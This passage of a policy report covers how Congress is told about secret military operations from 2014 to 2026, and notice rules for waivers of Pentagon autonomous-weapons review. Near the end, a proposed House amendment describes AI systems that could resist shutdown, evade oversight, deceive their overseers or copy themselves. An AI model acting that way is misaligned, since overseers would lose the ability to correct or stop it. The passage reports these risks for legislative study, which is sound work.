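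The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, issued its opinion that August. It declined to judge whether the notice rule was constitutional and treated both statutes as valid. It found that the Pentagon had broken the appropriations act by spending nearly $1 million on the transfer without the required notice. It also found that, because no money was legally available for the transfer, the Pentagon had violated the Antideficiency Act, which forbids agencies to spend more than Congress has provided.

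The Antideficiency Act makes a knowing and willful violation a crime, but prosecutors charged nobody over the exchange. The Government Accountability Office cannot punish agencies, so it could only tell the Pentagon to report the violation. In September, when the five men had been in Qatar for more than three months, the House voted 249 to 163 for a nonbinding resolution condemning the administration for failing to give notice.

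## Notice of military operations: Iran and Venezuela, 2025 and 2026

The Obama administration owed Congress notice of the Bergdahl exchange because one statute specifically covered transfers out of Guantanamo. For most secret operations abroad, the duty to notify Congress depends on how the executive branch labels the operation. If it is covert action, the 1991 law requires a finding and a report to the intelligence committees or, in rare cases, to the Gang of Eight. If the government means to acknowledge the operation, the law's exceptions for military and law enforcement activity can exempt it. An acknowledged attack falls mainly under the War Powers Resolution of 1973.

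Under the War Powers Resolution, the president "in every possible instance shall consult with Congress" before sending forces into hostilities. The president must also report to Congress within 48 hours of sending them and end the operation within 60 days, or 90 in an emergency, unless Congress approves it. The Resolution does not name the members to consult or, unlike the covert action law, require a president who consulted nobody to explain why. Jacobson (2026), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes telling the Gang of Eight in advance as a longstanding practice for military operations too. Obama briefed them before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, according to Abdalla, in *Marco Rubio briefs senior members of Congress on Iran*.

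Under President Donald Trump, the practice varied widely across three operations in just over eight months:

| | Strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, June 21, 2025 | Capture of Nicolás Maduro, January 3, 2026 | Opening of the Iran war, February 28, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who heard beforehand | The four Republicans among the eight; one Democrat, who did not learn the target | None of the eight | The eight, at a briefing four days earlier; seven of them again by telephone the night before |
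| Who heard during or after | The other three Democrats | Republican leaders from about 4 a.m.; other members through the day | The armed services committees |
| Reason for not telling more members beforehand | Imminent danger, and no legal duty to call anyone | Changing conditions, the risk of leaks, and the operation's status as an arrest | None needed for the eight |

### The calls of June 2025

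Officials gave conflicting accounts of when congressional leaders were told about the June strikes on Iran. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the next morning that they were notified "after the planes were safely out" (Washington Examiner, *Hegseth says congressional leaders told of US attack on Iran*, 2025). White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said the administration had called leaders of both parties beforehand. CNN first reported that the Democratic leaders, Chuck Schumer in the Senate and Hakeem Jeffries in the House, were told only afterward. Ferris and Rimmer corrected the story in *Trump administration briefed top Republicans before Iran strikes, but not some Democrats* after a source conceded that Schumer had received a call around 6 p.m., a little less than an hour before the attack.

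The accounts are mostly consistent when checked for each of the eight members. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader John Thune, both Republicans, knew of the strikes in advance. So did Tom Cotton and Rick Crawford, the Republican chairs of the intelligence committees, according to Axios' *Jeffries fumes at Trump for blindsiding Congress on Iran strikes* (2025). Schumer learned that military action was imminent but not which country it would hit. Officials tried several times to reach Jeffries and failed. Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, heard nothing until the attack was over. Himes said he found out on Twitter, in an interview quoted in Washington Examiner's *Hakeem Jeffries says ‘Gang of Eight’ has yet to be briefed*.

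Hegseth's statement was therefore true of three of the eight. The Gang of Eight had no group briefing, but five members knew something beforehand, so some later articles are wrong to say that the group received no notice at all. Of those five, only the president's allies knew the target.

Leavitt called the contacts a courtesy and argued that Article II let Trump order the strikes without notifying anyone in Congress, Axios reported. But the War Powers Resolution requires consultation "in every possible instance," and it was clearly possible here, since officials had reached four Republicans. Hegseth said the strikes had complied with the resolution's notification requirements, which is a fair claim only about the 48-hour report. Johnson argued that the danger had been too urgent to wait for Congress to act, which is a reason for not holding a vote but not for failing to telephone Warner.

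Jeffries said the White House could not name a "single example" of a leak from a Gang of Eight briefing. He had told House Democrats to expect a classified briefing on Tuesday, June 24, but no lawmakers received one until that Thursday, according to the Associated Press's *Trump officials give their first classified briefing to Congress* (2025).

### The CIA's acknowledged authority in Venezuela

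On October 15, 2025, the *New York Times* reported that Trump had authorized the CIA to take covert action in Venezuela, and Trump confirmed it the same day. *Trump Confirms Report He Authorized CIA Action in Venezuela* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that he gave two reasons, that Venezuela had emptied its prisons into the United States and that drugs were coming from there. He would not say whether the CIA could act against Maduro, Venezuela's president, according to the Associated Press (2025). It was unusual for a president to announce covert action, and the public still did not know what the authorization allowed.

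Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, complained of "no transparency, oversight, or apparent guardrails," in remarks quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations. Her committee had lost its right to covert action reports in 1980, but the intelligence committees still had theirs. Just Security's *Will the Intelligence Committees Meet the Challenge of CIA Covert Action*, by a former staff director of a House subcommittee, points out that the intelligence committees could also demand any material on the program, including its legal basis. Little is public about what they received, or whether the finding went to both full committees or only to the Gang of Eight.

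In late December a CIA drone struck a dock that Venezuelan drug cartels were thought to use, the first known direct American operation on Venezuelan soil in the campaign. Trump mentioned the strike in a radio interview but would not say whether the military or the CIA had carried it out. *CIA behind strike at Venezuelan dock* (2025), an Associated Press story published by Michigan Public, attributed it to the CIA, citing two people familiar with the operation. The story suggested that Trump might have chosen the CIA because lawmakers would look less closely at its action than at a military strike. That motive is the reporters' guess, but there is a trade-off between treating a strike as covert action and treating it as a military operation. The covert action law is stricter about prior notice than the War Powers Resolution, but those who receive the notice can say almost nothing about it.

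### The capture of Maduro

In early November, hours before the Senate voted on a resolution to block an attack on Venezuela, Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser, briefed lawmakers in a classified session. Two people who attended said he told them that the United States lacked legal authority to invade and oust Maduro, and that trying would carry major risks. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said he asked Rubio whether the military buildup would lead to attacks on Venezuelan territory, and Rubio said no. The resolution failed narrowly. *Trump administration misled Congress before Maduro raid, Democrats say* (2026), a Washington Post story published in the Philadelphia Inquirer, gives these accounts.

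Two months later, American forces bombed targets in Venezuela, seized Maduro and his wife at a compound in Caracas and took them to New York for trial on drug charges. Rubio called Johnson at 4 a.m. He tried to call Warner after the raid had begun but did not reach him. Himes said he had received "zero outreach" and that Hegseth's staff had contacted only committee aides, according to MEAWW's *Rep Jim Himes claims Trump ignored Congress in Venezuela operation*. Late that morning, key members received a short written notice that the president had approved a "military operation." Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, protested in a letter published by his office that, by Trump's own account, oil executives had heard of the plans before members of Congress did.

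Democrats accused Rubio of having lied in November. He answered that members had asked about an invasion, and "this was not that." Like Abrams's 1986 answer about foreign money, the reply depends on a narrow reading of the question. It does not fit Smith's question, which Smith says was about attacks on Venezuelan territory.

### The case for silence and the replies

Rubio argued that advance notice was impractical because the raid might never have happened. At a news conference that day, he called it a "trigger-based mission" and said officials had watched the conditions night after night. He said they could not call members to tell them, "We may do this at some point in the next 15 days." Trump added that "Congress will leak," though he also said the Venezuelans "knew we were coming at some point." Two days later, Johnson argued that even assembling the eight during the December holiday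 would have set off alerts and could have led to American deaths. The Washington Times (2026) reported all three men's remarks.

At a Senate hearing, Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, argued to Rubio that months of rehearsal had left time to notify Congress. Rubio replied that forces rehearse partly to find out whether a mission is feasible, and that this one was not a real possibility until very late in December, when negotiations with Maduro had failed and Trump saw the options (Washington Examiner, *Rubio says Maduro capture was ‘trigger-based operation’*). He said that the window for acting was narrow and that he had to defer to the Pentagon on operational security. A Pentagon contractor had leaked the plan, and Rubio said publication would have endangered lives or probably forced a cancellation.

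The reply partly answers Coons's point, since a president has little to consult about while a plan is only a rehearsal. But the plan was more than that by December 22, twelve days before the raid, when officials described the operation to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. A CNN report carried by KEYT quotes the office's opinion on this, which Newsday says is 22 pages long and dated December 23. Cotton later said the plan had not leaked during four days of waiting for the right weather. The administration therefore had a plan definite enough for its lawyers to approve, and then several days to tell eight people. Susan Collins, a Maine Republican who had voted against the November resolution, also said Congress should have heard earlier.

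Secrecy mattered more here than in June, because Maduro could have moved if someone had warned him and a nuclear site could not. But bin Laden could have moved too, and Obama had briefed the eight. The leak Rubio described came from inside the executive branch, so it supports limiting how many people know, but not the idea that members of Congress are the most likely to leak. Weeks before the raid, Trump had said he would not brief lawmakers ahead of any land operation, according to The Pulse of NH's *Republicans largely back Trump on Venezuela action, Democrats decry it as unjustified*. The decision not to tell them therefore came before the weather problem and the narrow window.

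The administration argued that the raid was law enforcement. Rubio called it "an arrest of two indicted fugitives." In an interview quoted in a news story that the blog Awesome Capital (2026) reposted, Cotton said that nobody notifies Congress when the FBI is about to arrest a drug trafficker in the United States. The Office of Legal Counsel provided the legal basis for the argument in an opinion that the Justice Department released in redacted form on January 13. The opinion concluded that the use of force did not amount to war, according to *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* (Pompilio, 2026). The House Republican Policy Committee relied on the opinion in a memo defending the raid, and also cited the president's inherent constitutional power over law enforcement.

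That argument bears on whether Trump needed a vote, but does much less to excuse the lack of consultation. The duty to consult applies whenever forces enter hostilities, whatever their purpose, and this raid, unlike an FBI arrest at home, involved bombing a foreign capital. The administration also used the label inconsistently. It called the raid an arrest when members asked why nobody had told them, but when the 48-hour deadline arrived on January 5, Trump sent Congress a report of the kind the War Powers Resolution requires for military operations. The report (Reiss Center on Law and Security, *Report 20260105A*, 2026) describes "targeted and limited military strikes" to further the arrest, cites Article II and gives no expected duration.

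Some critics also overstated the law by treating the Gang of Eight as a body that the president must brief before any attack. Michael Glennon, a professor of constitutional law at Tufts, told Jacobson that the raid "simply cannot fit" the definition of a covert operation, because the government meant to acknowledge it. The statute that names the eight therefore did not apply, and the critics' legal case rests on the vaguer duty to consult.

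That evening Rubio, Hegseth and others briefed congressional leaders for two hours, longer than the raid had lasted. The leaders of the armed services and foreign affairs committees joined the Gang of Eight, bringing attendance to about 16. Schumer said the session "posed far more questions than it ever answered."

### Notice before the Iran war

On February 24, 2026, Rubio spent an hour briefing the Gang of Eight on a possible attack on Iran. Seven weeks earlier, he had said that officials could not warn Congress of an operation that might not happen. After the briefing, Schumer said "this is serious" and that the administration had to make its case to the American people, but he did not elaborate.

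On the night of Friday, February 27, Rubio phoned the Gang of Eight and reached seven of them. Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that he did not reach Himes. The United States and Israel attacked within hours, and the Pentagon notified the armed services committees once the strikes were under way. The complaints after the Maduro raid may have encouraged Rubio to brief the eight this time. Briefing them was also easier because a second aircraft carrier was already heading to the region and the press expected an attack.

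This was the best notice of the three, but it gave the eight no power to stop the attack. Himes said that everything he had heard from the administration, before and after the strikes, confirmed "a war of choice with no strategic endgame" (Gringlas, 2026, *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers*). Warner objected that Trump had warned that Americans might die but had gone ahead without authorization.

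### Votes in a Republican Congress

Members opposed to the operations could force votes on ending them, which opponents of a covert action cannot do. Under the War Powers Resolution, certain measures to end hostilities are "privileged," so leaders cannot simply keep them off the floor. But Republicans controlled both chambers, and at first they voted with the president.

After the Maduro raid, the Senate voted to advance a resolution on Venezuela, but it failed after some Republicans changed their minds. On the morning of the raid, Mike Lee of Utah had asked what could justify it without a vote in Congress. Hours later, after a call from Rubio, he wrote that it "likely" fell within the president's authority. Most Republicans backed the Iran war in the first votes in March. The Council on Foreign Relations (2026) reported that Todd Young of Indiana, who had supported a limit on further action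 in Venezuela, warned that limiting the president's options in the middle of a conflict would increase the danger. By late May, five of nine Senate measures on the war had failed, mostly by 47 to 53, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Analysing US Congressional oversight over the Iran war* (2026).

On May 1 the war reached the Resolution's 60-day limit. Trump wrote to Congress that there had been no exchange of fire since a ceasefire on April 7 and that the hostilities "have terminated," according to My Central Oregon's *Trump sends War Powers letters to Congress* (2026). He did not ask for authorization.

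Support for the president then slipped. On May 19 the Senate voted 50 to 47 to take a resolution out of committee (Anderson, *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, 2026). The next day, House leaders postponed their own vote and sent members home early. The House passed its version on June 3 by 215 to 208, with four Republicans in favor (Michigan Public, *House passes war powers resolution directing Trump to end hostilities with Iran*, 2026). The Senate agreed on June 23 by 50 to 48, again with four Republicans in favor (Michigan Public, *In symbolic vote, Congress directs Trump to remove forces from Iran war*, 2026).

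It was the first time both chambers had passed such a resolution. The resolution did not go to the president for signature, and a 1983 Supreme Court ruling against legislative vetoes makes it doubtful that such a measure can bind him. Prothom Alo's *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump* reported that Trump called the vote "poorly timed and meaningless." He later declared the ceasefire over and resumed bombing. According to Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One*, his administration seems to treat the new strikes as separate hostilities, which would restart the 60-day clock.

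Telling the eight in advance had also not kept the rest of Congress informed. In June, three senior House Democrats, including Himes, wrote to Rubio that the administration had left Congress "in the dark" for more than 15 weeks and had refused to testify publicly. Their letter, published by the House Armed Services Committee Democrats (2026), also asked for the terms of a memorandum that the United States and Iran had agreed to on June 15.

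### The election and the next Congress

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Nearly three in four voters told pollsters that the Iran war was a major factor in their vote, and Vice President JD Vance said the next day that "the reason we lost is the war." *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) reports both the poll result and Vance's remark, and urges the new Congress to demand answers about what Curlee calls an assault on the intelligence agencies. In October, *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* (Cassidy and Swick, 2026) made a similar appeal about the Pentagon.

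The most detailed demands come from the former executive branch lawyers who wrote the Just Security article on ending the war. They want Congress to bar money for further unauthorized fighting with Iran, and then to rewrite the War Powers Resolution along the lines of two bills from the Biden years. These bills would:

- cut off funds automatically for offensive hostilities that Congress has not authorized
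- shorten the 60-day limit to 20 days
- define "hostilities" and other terms that presidents have interpreted to suit themselves
- require a fuller report within seven days of the fighting's start, unless the forces have already withdrawn

The last of these addresses a gap in the present rules. After the 48-hour report, a president owes Congress no further report until the 60 days run out. But a later report can do little about a short operation, as the lawyers' own figures show. Of the nearly 40 reports they examined of hostilities that presidents had justified as rescues, protection of Americans or responses to threats, 30 concerned operations that had ended within a day or two, before the president reported them.

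An automatic funding cut-off would be stronger than a resolution because it needs no new vote and is backed by the Antideficiency Act. The Bergdahl case is a reason for caution, since the Pentagon broke that act and nobody faced charges.

Democrats will have the majority in January 2027 but not the votes to overcome a Senate filibuster or a veto on their own, as Lawfare's *Congress’s Options for Ending the Iran War* points out. They will need to attach limits to bills that Trump wants, and probably to win over some Republicans. CBS News' *Democrats want to force Trump to end the Iran war* found their plan still unclear in November. They will immediately gain the committee chairs, and with them control of hearings and document requests. The intelligence committees could, for example, ask for the legal basis of the CIA's authority in Venezuela with a majority behind the request.

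### Party control and notice

Even with their party in control of Congress, the Republican leaders Johnson and Thune learned of the Maduro raid only after it began. Republican control mattered more afterward, when the party's leaders defended the silence, delayed votes and ran the committees that could have investigated. The president had little to fear from them until the war became unpopular, and even then only eight Republicans across the two chambers voted for the June resolution. Warner, though in the minority, blamed Congress as a whole. "We've not used our power," he said in March, NOTUS reported.

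Members of Congress have not always sided with a president of their own party. Goldwater, a Republican chairman under a Republican president, denounced Casey over the mines in 1984, and some of Carter's sharpest critics in 1980 were Democrats. An opposition majority does not ensure that a president will give notice. Democrats controlled the House throughout 1985 and 1986, when Reagan hid the arms sales. An opposition majority can do much more once a secret is out, as the 1987 hearings showed. The Trump administration's operations were public within hours, so a Democratic Congress in 2027 could investigate them without having to discover them.

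## Notice to Congress when the Pentagon waives its autonomous weapons review

The covert action law and the War Powers Resolution require officials to notify Congress of operations. Since December 2025, the Pentagon has also had to tell Congress when it waives a required review of an autonomous weapon, one that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator once activated. This is probably the closest US law comes to making officials report that they have set aside a safety check on military AI.

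### Who reviews the weapons, and who can skip the review

The review comes from DoD Directive 3000.09. Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in 2012, and the Biden administration revised it in January 2023 (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023). A directive is an internal order, so the Pentagon can change it without Congress.

Its central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A person does not have to control the weapon by hand. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, quote a Congressional Research Service analyst's example in which a person assesses the area, decides to deploy the weapon and then leaves it to operate on its own. A Pentagon official went further in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI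 Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop."

Weapons that the directive covers go through the ordinary weapons review and then a second one by senior officials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, three of them must approve a weapon at each of two stages:

- before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff
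- before fielding: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman

Any of the three can therefore block a weapon by withholding approval, which makes the review much like a safety veto. But the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need," and any reviewing official may ask for a waiver.

A waiver skips the reviewers' judgment rather than reversing it as an override would, so there may be no written objection for Congress to ask about. The reviewers may also be as eager for the weapon as the officials who want to field it. Emil Michael, who is one of the three reviewers as under secretary for research and engineering, strongly advocates military AI. If he and the other two approve a weapon quickly, those officials won't need a waiver.

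### Three reporting duties

Congress has added to the Pentagon's reporting duties in each of the last three annual defense authorization acts, which set Pentagon policy and authorize its spending. The reports go to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers, known together as the congressional defense committees.

The act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to brief these committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the change. The act for fiscal year 2025 added an annual report, first due by December 31, 2025, and continuing through 2029. According to DefenseScoop's (2024) description of the final text, the report must list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, those that have received a waiver and those still under review, with the dates of approvals and waivers. Because the report is annual, a waiver issued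 in January could go unreported until the end of the year.

The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* removed most of that delay by requiring the secretary of defense to notify the committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver under the directive "or any successor directive." The notice must give the reasons for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, though the secretary may add a classified annex. The section also amended the annual report, apparently to cover waivers of legal review.

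Basumallik and colleagues found that section 1061 requires the Pentagon to state a waiver's "anticipated duration" but not to tell the committees if it extends the waiver. An official could estimate six months, notify Congress once and keep the waiver in force for years. Older waivers might not reappear in the annual reports. Basumallik and colleagues propose requiring a further notice for each extension and regular updates on waivers that have no end date.

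The section also requires notice only if somebody issues a waiver. If officials decide that a weapon falls outside the senior review, or a superior orders it into use and nobody does the paperwork, there is no waiver to report. Reagan's telephone approval of the first missile sale to Iran likewise left officials with no finding to report.

### What is known about waivers so far

Little is publicly known about waivers. In 2019 the Pentagon said the directive had not yet required any weapon to go through the senior review, according to Breaking Defense. The publication pointed out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with the power to kill, or that the Pentagon had waived the review for any that did. After the 2023 revision, it was still unclear whether any weapon had ever gone through the review.

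The public could remain unaware of a waiver that the Pentagon had properly reported under Section 1061. The notices are unclassified, but the law does not require the Pentagon or the committees to publish them. The department has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

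### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security (NSPM-11). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year afterward.

A week after the order, Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that such a "compressed" schedule raised serious questions about whether anyone had analyzed the risks to American troops. He wrote that the 2023 procedures are meant to ensure that a weapon works as intended, stays within geographical limits, lets operators shut it off and withstands enemy tampering. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that host countries might then restrict American bases. An adversary could also provoke such an incident by manipulating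 a hastily fielded weapon.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treated the update as still pending on July 24. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since finished the update or what the update did to the waiver. On December 2, Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described plans for a new military command for drones and robots but did not mention a revised directive.

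The rewrite could matter more than any single waiver. If the Pentagon narrows the list of weapons that need senior review, or drops the review altogether, officials will need fewer waivers and Congress will receive fewer notices under section 1061. The notice requirement covers "any successor directive," but it applies only when officials waive a review that the directive still requires. Congress would then depend on the briefing required by the 2024 act, which comes up to 30 days after the change.

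The administration has openly favored speed. In a January strategy memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The same month, he ordered the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon cut it off from contracts. With fewer limits in vendor contracts, the Pentagon's own review of autonomous weapons matters more.

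The planned drone command adds to the pressure because its organizers want it to begin operating by October 1, 2027. They intend to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, but the memo Vincent obtained says the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not come.

### Slotkin's waiver

Two Democratic senators proposed stricter rules in 2026. One of them, Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* on March 17. It would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to launch nuclear weapons, to monitor people in the United States without an individual legal basis, or to kill with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision." Other uses of AI in autonomous weapons would have to follow the January 25, 2023 version of the directive, so the Pentagon could not loosen that requirement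 by rewriting the directive.

The secretary of defense could waive the limits on autonomous weapons, but only "without delegation." The secretary would have to certify in writing to the defense committees that extraordinary circumstances affecting national security require the waiver, and that the weapon is no more likely to act against its commander's intent than trained human operators doing the same job under the same conditions. A waiver would last up to a year, and the secretary could renew it for up to another year.

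The Pentagon would notify Congress within five days of a waiver for development or fielding, or of any substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings. The notices would include test results, the area and period of intended use, and the procedures for switching the weapon off. The rule on changes addresses a problem that the mining of Nicaragua's harbors exposed in 1984, when Casey could treat a new step as part of a program he had already reported. Requiring a new certification for any extension past one year would also partly fill the gap in section 1061.

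The text is unclear about whether the certification must come before the waiver. The secretary may grant a waiver only "if" the certification goes to the committees, which suggests that it must, but the notice clause allows five days after the waiver to submit the same certification. An administration would probably read the text as allowing it to grant the waiver first.

Sen. Slotkin's office, in *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026), described the bill as a ban on firing autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization. The waiver applies to that ban. In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, the anthropologist Roberto González called the undefined word "appropriate" a loophole that could make the bill meaningless. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the exceptions were very strict, but conceded that the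 Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress" if it is determined to.

### Gillibrand's prior notice and incident reports

Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced her bill on June 2, and her office's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026) describes its main provisions. The secretary would designate certain uses of AI in nuclear operations, lethal targeting, domestic surveillance and cyber operations as "high-consequence." Each system would need written approval from an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and the defense committees would have to receive notice 15 days before it went into operation. In extraordinary circumstances, the notice could come up to 48 hours after the first deployment. Reagan and the first President Bush refused to accept a 48-hour limit for covert action.

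The bill would also ban most fully autonomous weapons, with exceptions for purposes such as missile defense, cybersecurity and non-lethal force. To field a weapon outside the exceptions, the secretary would have to petition Congress for a joint resolution of approval, so Congress would vote on the weapon rather than just receive notice of it. The approval would last three years. A joint resolution goes to the president like any other bill, so it avoids the constitutional problem that weakened the Iran war resolution of June 2026. John Ramming Chappell, of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, told Responsible Statecraft that a vote was better than waivers limited only by a president's findings and reports.

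Another provision would require contractors with frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about security breaches, such as the theft of a model, and within seven days about "concerning model behavior." The Pentagon would then have seven days to notify Congress, so Congress could hear about a worrying model two weeks after the contractor's reporting period began.

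That is slower than Slotkin's five days, but someone outside the executive branch would know about the problem. The Casey agreements failed in 1986 partly because the committee could learn of an operation only from the CIA. Under Gillibrand's bill, the contractor would also know that it had sent a report and that Congress should have received it. But the bill would not require the contractor to tell Congress directly, and a company that depends on Pentagon contracts has little reason to volunteer the information.

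### The 2027 defense bill

In June Slotkin told NOTUS that she expected the 2027 defense bill to include her legislation (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*). *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reported that the Senate Armed Services Committee instead largely followed a proposal by two other Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted. The committee approved the bill on June 10.

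The Senate text would put the review of autonomous weapons into statute, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it by rewriting a directive. It would set testing standards and create a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. It would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a weapon. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it was not trying to slow the Pentagon down.

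Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Senate text does not directly address the existing waiver, so it is unclear whether the waiver would survive. The text could also interfere with section 1061, which covers waivers under a directive. If Congress moved the review into statute and later allowed exceptions by statute, it would need to require notice of those exceptions too.

The House text is looser and would leave most of the detail to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its policy and would require procedures to identify the commanders responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force.

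House members also proposed amendments on waivers and on loss of control:

- Jill Tokuda of Hawaii, in the House Armed Services Committee's *Amendment to H.R. 8800*, would require human approval for any use of a weapon. The secretary could waive this only by submitting a report to the defense committees.
- An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee would require notice of a waiver within five days, including the weapon's safeguards and the mission for which the Pentagon expected to use it.
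- Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would bar Pentagon money for certain advanced AI systems, including ones that can resist shutdown.

Foushee's amendment comes closest to the concerns behind a safety veto, and it has two bans that bear on shutdown. One applies after the secretary determines that a system poses "an unacceptable risk to human control." The secretary would first have to write criteria and a testing protocol, and let the developer respond. The ban would not take effect if the secretary never made the determination, and the amendment does not require the secretary to notify Congress of a decision not to make one.

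The other ban applies without a determination. It covers any advanced system that could, without human authorization, resist shutdown, evade oversight or deceive the people responsible for it "through reasonably foreseeable use or modification." It also covers systems that could copy or substantially improve themselves without permission. Read literally, this might exclude a large share of capable models, and the text contains no waiver, so the Pentagon would have a strong incentive to interpret it narrowly. The amendment would leave Directive 3000.09 in force and require the secretary to report on the risks within 180 days and publish an unclassified summary.

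The House passed its defense bill on July 22 by 216 to 212. A Senate motion to begin debate had failed eight days earlier, with 50 senators in favor and 46 opposed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). By July 24 the Senate had taken no further step toward debate. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a Republican summary of the year's defense spending bill, refers to the Senate's defense bill by its number and not as an enacted law. Bills that this Congress has not passed will expire in early January, and Slotkin and Gillibrand would then have to reintroduce theirs in a Congress that their party controls.

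### How the texts compare with the 1980 Act

| Text | Who must sign | Who is told | When | Can the action start before notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 | Nobody, though the president must make a finding | Both intelligence committees, or the Gang of Eight | Before the operation; otherwise "in a timely fashion" | Yes, if the president later explains why |
| 2024 defense act, on changes to the directive | Not specified | The defense committees | Within 30 days after the change | Yes |
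| 2025 defense act, on approvals and waivers | The secretary of defense submits the report | The defense committees | Once a year | Yes |
| Section 1061 of the 2026 act | The deputy secretary for the waiver; the secretary for the notice | The defense committees | Within 30 days after the waiver | Yes |
| Slotkin's bill | The secretary, personally | Congress, with a certification to the defense committees | Within five days after the waiver | Apparently yes |
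| Gillibrand's bill, on high-consequence uses | An under secretary or the vice chairman | The defense committees | 15 days before deployment | Only in extraordinary circumstances, for up to 48 hours |

Section 1061 improves on the 1980 Act in two ways. It sets a fixed deadline for notice, in days, which the intelligence committees tried and failed to obtain after Iran-Contra. It also does not allow notice to only eight members, because secret details can go in the classified annex. The notice reaches the appropriations committees, whose members can cut funding for a weapon they distrust without first having to explain a secret to their colleagues.

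The weakness of section 1061 is that it never requires prior notice, which the 1980 Act at least makes the normal rule. An urgent waiver is most likely in wartime, when 30 days can cover most of the fighting. If the Pentagon had waived the review for a weapon on February 28, 2026, the day the Iran war began, notice would have been due by March 30, eight days before the ceasefire.

Waiving the weapons review also requires less senior approval than covert action does. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review without involving the president. The 1980 Act left the covert action finding to the president, and since 1991 the president has had to put it in writing, which makes it harder to deny having known. Slotkin's bill would move the waiver decision up one rank, to the secretary.

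Neither the 1980 Act nor section 1061 sets a penalty for failing to notify Congress, and Slotkin's bill would not add one. González asked what sanctions would apply to people who broke the proposed laws, and whether they would amount to more than "a slap on the wrist." The Tokuda and Foushee amendments come closest to imposing a consequence. Under Tokuda's, a waiver would have no legal effect without the report. This partly revives the 1974 approach, which made the power to act depend on telling Congress. Under Foushee's, spending on a prohibited system would violate a funding ban, as the Bergdahl exchange did in 2014, though nobody faced charges for the exchange.

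## An AGI project with a safety veto: what notice of an override could do

As of December 2026, no US government project to build AGI is publicly known, so no president has had a safety veto to override in one. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force that he launched around the same time is therefore a task force on AI in general, not a project to build AGI. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the force carries out an accord with six AI developers, and that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety standards. The force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence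 Force* (Stan, 2026).

### Safety decisions and secrecy in 2026

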